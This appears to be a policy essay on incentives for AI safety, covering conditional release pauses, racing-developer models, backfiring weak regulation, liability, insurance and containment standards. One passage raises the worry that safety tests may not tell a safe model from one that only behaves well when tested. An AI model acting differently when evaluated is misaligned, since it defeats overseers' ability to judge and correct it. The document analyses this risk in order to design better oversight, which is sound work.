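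Suppose a developer would earn a hypothetical $50 million a week from a new model. If the law delays the model for a fixed six weeks, finishing the safeguards early earns the developer nothing. If the delay lasts until the safeguards pass a test, finishing two weeks early earns $100 million. A limit on computing power does not offer this reward, because the limit is the same however good the developer's safeguards are.

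Withholding a model encourages spending on the safety measures that must improve before the restriction ends. Anthropic's pause on general release ends when its misuse classifiers are good enough, so it encourages work on classifiers but adds little incentive to protect the model's weights or contain the model inside the company. The incentive is also weaker if the developer can use the model internally during the pause. Anthropic's delay of pretraining covers weight security and alignment as well, but the company itself decides when it has done enough.

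Lifland prefers limits on computing power. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, but he thinks that, given the current science of risk assessment, decisions to block will inevitably depend on disputed judgments. This is a serious weakness in Amodei's proposal, because if a test can't distinguish a safe model from one that merely behaves well when tested, a developer gains as much from passing the test as from making the model safe.

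In another essay, Amodei compares AI with aircraft and wants regulators to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. The power to reverse a release would help somewhat, because a developer that passed a test with superficial fixes could later be forced to withdraw the product, but it would not help if the first failure were a catastrophe.

Reputation could reward safety even without a law. When new employees joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the wider effort a "Race to the Top" and says it works best when Anthropic leads the field, though he concedes that Anthropic's lead also speeds up everyone's progress.

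Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but worries that candidates will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. He also considers the standards Anthropic is racing toward far too low to justify the extra speed. Hiring probably spreads cheap practices that candidates can see, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of sales.

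### Safer methods and faster races

Progress in safety research can encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model of three racing developers, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. Gan calculates what happens if a month of this research produces more knowledge than in the main case.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the original pace | Computing power that developers then devote to stronger models | Chance of catastrophe at the new pace |
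|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The developers speed up because waiting another month now prevents less harm, while the prize for winning is as large as before. Their going faster cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain, so better safety research is still well worth having.

Gan also considers requiring developers to raise safety's share of their computing power from 5 to 25 percent, which cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into stronger models and leaving none for customers. A common rule delaying all three developers by up to 12 months would lower the chance more, to 47 percent, without increasing safety's share.

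Extra spending has a modest effect in Gan's model partly because the model assumes that half of what developers learn about safety requires no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. Five times the computing power therefore speeds up learning by only about 60 percent. If safety research today is limited mainly by computing power, Gan's figures underestimate the effect of extra spending.

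The developers in this model also can't choose their safety spending, because Gan sets it. The results therefore don't show whether a developer that withholds a model would spend more or less on safety. They also don't refute Amodei's argument, because Gan's developers are free to speed up as safety improves, whereas a rule that blocked models until they met a standard would limit how much they could speed up. The results do count against policies that pay for safety research without limiting speed.

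### When a weak rule reduces safety

Much of the AI that hospitals and banks use is a general model that one company trained and another adapted for the industry. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety rule that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest model, the developer works on safety first and the specialist adds to it. Safer products earn more, the two companies share the revenue, and each company's costs rise with the square of its effort. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where both companies have equal costs and split the revenue equally.

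| Rule | Developer's safety effort | Specialist's safety effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49, specialist responsible | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product must reach 1, specialist responsible | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

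Without a rule, the developer works on safety because the specialist will not make up for everything the developer leaves out. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist. Final safety falls slightly, and the specialist loses nearly all of its profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some rule of this kind backfires for any split of the revenue that gives each company a share. A rule cannot backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have reached without it. The danger is therefore greatest when a regulator picks an easy standard to avoid upsetting anyone.

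The specialist has some protection because it can withhold the product. If the law requires a safety level of 1, the specialist will drop the product unless the developer contributes at least 0.29, which is more than the developer would have contributed without a rule. A hospital that is able to refuse an unsafe agent puts similar pressure on its supplier. The pressure is weak if the hospital has only one supplier and can't do without it.

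Rules for both companies work best in this example. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they would without any rule. They could agree to the same effort voluntarily, but the specialist would then gain by doing less than it promised. The law makes the promise binding. Real regulators would find this harder, because the model assumes that safety can be measured on a single scale that everyone can read.

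### Liability, insurance and containment standards

A firm that has to pay for outsiders' losses has a reason to reduce them, but the cheapest way may be to use less AI. If Choi's hospital had to pay for all the losses it causes, it would keep the old system and cut its use from 1.50 to 0.34. Halving λ would then be worth 0.74 to the hospital, compared with 1.23 without liability, because it would have so little AI use left to protect.

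Liability still protects people much better in this example. After the hospital halves λ, the total expected loss, including the hospital's own, is 1.4 with full liability and 7.7 without it. Where damage is severe, full liability may therefore encourage withholding more than it encourages better controls. In industries with smaller losses, where firms would keep using AI widely, full liability should reward controls more.

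Amodei wants narrower liability. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from lawsuits. Both men think liability is necessary but not enough. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so a developer worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one.

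Some American laws reward security controls directly. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defense against some lawsuits over a data breach if its security program follows a recognized framework. Since January 2021, federal law has told health officials setting fines to consider whether a hospital had recognized security practices in place for the previous 12 months. A hospital can count on this reward before any breach happens. But victims of a breach may get less compensation, and a framework written before AI agents became common may not require the controls that agents need.

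If developers were liable only for products they release, they would have an incentive to keep models internal. A California win in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack would weaken that incentive and give developers a stronger reason to contain the models they use themselves.

Insurers reward safety controls when they check them and charge well-protected firms less, but a blanket exclusion for AI provides no such reward. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, offered optional wording for general liability policies that excludes harm caused by generative AI. A firm whose insurer adopts this wording can't regain its cover by narrowing an agent's permissions, though it would save the full amount of any loss it prevented. A large firm might therefore improve its controls, while a small firm that a single uninsured claim could bankrupt has more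 reason not to use AI at all. Cyber insurance is usually a separate policy, so this exclusion need not affect cover for a data breach.

Regulators can also require particular controls, which Choi distinguishes from rules that make firms spend a minimum amount on security. A hospital could meet a spending rule by buying more monitoring software and still let every agent access every record. A containment standard would instead require separate data, narrow permissions and a log of what each agent may do.

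Choi suggests letting firms deploy AI more widely if they meet such conditions. This rewards containment, just as Amodei's conditional pauses reward safeguards. A fixed cap on deployment does not, because a firm that improves its controls still isn't allowed to use more AI. But Choi's hospital expands its use so much once λ falls that the permitted level would have to reflect outsiders' losses as well as the quality of the controls.

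### What deferral costs

An organization that refuses a system also gives up what it would have learned by using it. *The deferral trap*, a paper published by the University of Maryland, accepts that AI can be opaque and dangerous without proper accountability. It argues that moving slowly and waiting for better governance is an understandable but incomplete response. Mussington, a professor at the university, asks whether organizations can bear the consequences if they keep putting off well-governed adoption while their adversaries do not.

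Choi's model covers a single period, so it leaves out this drawback. An extra calculation with the same formulas shows how it could matter. A year with the new system at λ = 2 would leave the hospital 0.63 worse off than a year with the old one. If its staff learned enough from that year to halve λ, the hospital would gain 1.23 in every later year and recover its loss in about six months. If λ fell only to 1.5, the hospital would go back to the old system and take about a year and a half to recover the loss.

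Experience can weaken controls as well as improve them, because staff who use an agent every day may grow comfortable with it and approve its actions without checking. Patients would also bear part of the risk while the hospital learned. The hospital could gain much of this experience from a trial on synthetic records, or by giving the agent only tasks that require little authority. Neither would show how busy staff behave when the agent can act on real records.

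The case for adoption is stronger for defensive uses. An attacker with a capable model can search a hospital's software for flaws whether or not the hospital uses AI. If the hospital refuses to scan its own software with a similar model, it avoids the risk of using the scanner, but the attacker can still find the flaws. A hospital can therefore refuse to use an AI agent for prescribing and still use AI for security.

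Mussington's argument applies less well to systems that do nothing for defense. A bank that delays deploying an agent that writes marketing emails loses some productivity, but it does not become easier to attack. The argument also concerns adoption with proper governance, so it offers little support to an organization that gives an agent wide access first and plans to add controls later.

### Protecting one organization or many

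A developer that trains a model not to open records it doesn't need protects patients at every hospital that uses the model, while separating a hospital's networks helps only that hospital and its patients. Models differed widely in the clinical tests by Lee and colleagues, which suggests that such work by developers can matter a great deal.

When customers withhold a more capable AI, they encourage its developer to spend on safety only if the developer loses sales and knows why. If a hospital keeps its old system without explaining, the developer can't tell whether it was worried about a breach or short of money. If many hospitals refused the same agent and named the permissions that worried them, the developer could see how much a safer design would earn.

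Developers have the strongest incentive to fund safety work that protects their own property. Better security for a model's weights keeps a valuable asset from rivals and a dangerous model from criminals. Developers have less incentive to fund a method that would make any company's models safer, because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose such a method costs $10 million to develop and would reduce expected losses by $4 million at each of three developers. The total benefit would be $12 million, but no single developer would pay for the work.

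Much of the work that Anthropic gave to reassigned product engineers in September protects the company and its customers. Later transfers included safety work, some of which could help other developers if Anthropic publishes it. The number of people moved is therefore a poor measure of how much safer AI in general will become.

Amodei expects published safety methods to spread to other companies. In Gan's model, developers who received a better method would use part of the benefit to go faster, but the danger would still fall. But if all three developers immediately published their research on making models more capable, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its own research added. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace a common rule would set.

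Withholding a model helps keep the race going, because rivals can't learn from it and its owner keeps a lead worth racing for. But Gan's result that publication ends the race holds only if developers publish everything immediately. If they published late or kept some findings back, part of the race would return, and foreign developers could use whatever they published. Developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing safety methods and keeping capability research private, though some findings, such as better ways to make a model follow instructions, improve both safety and capability.
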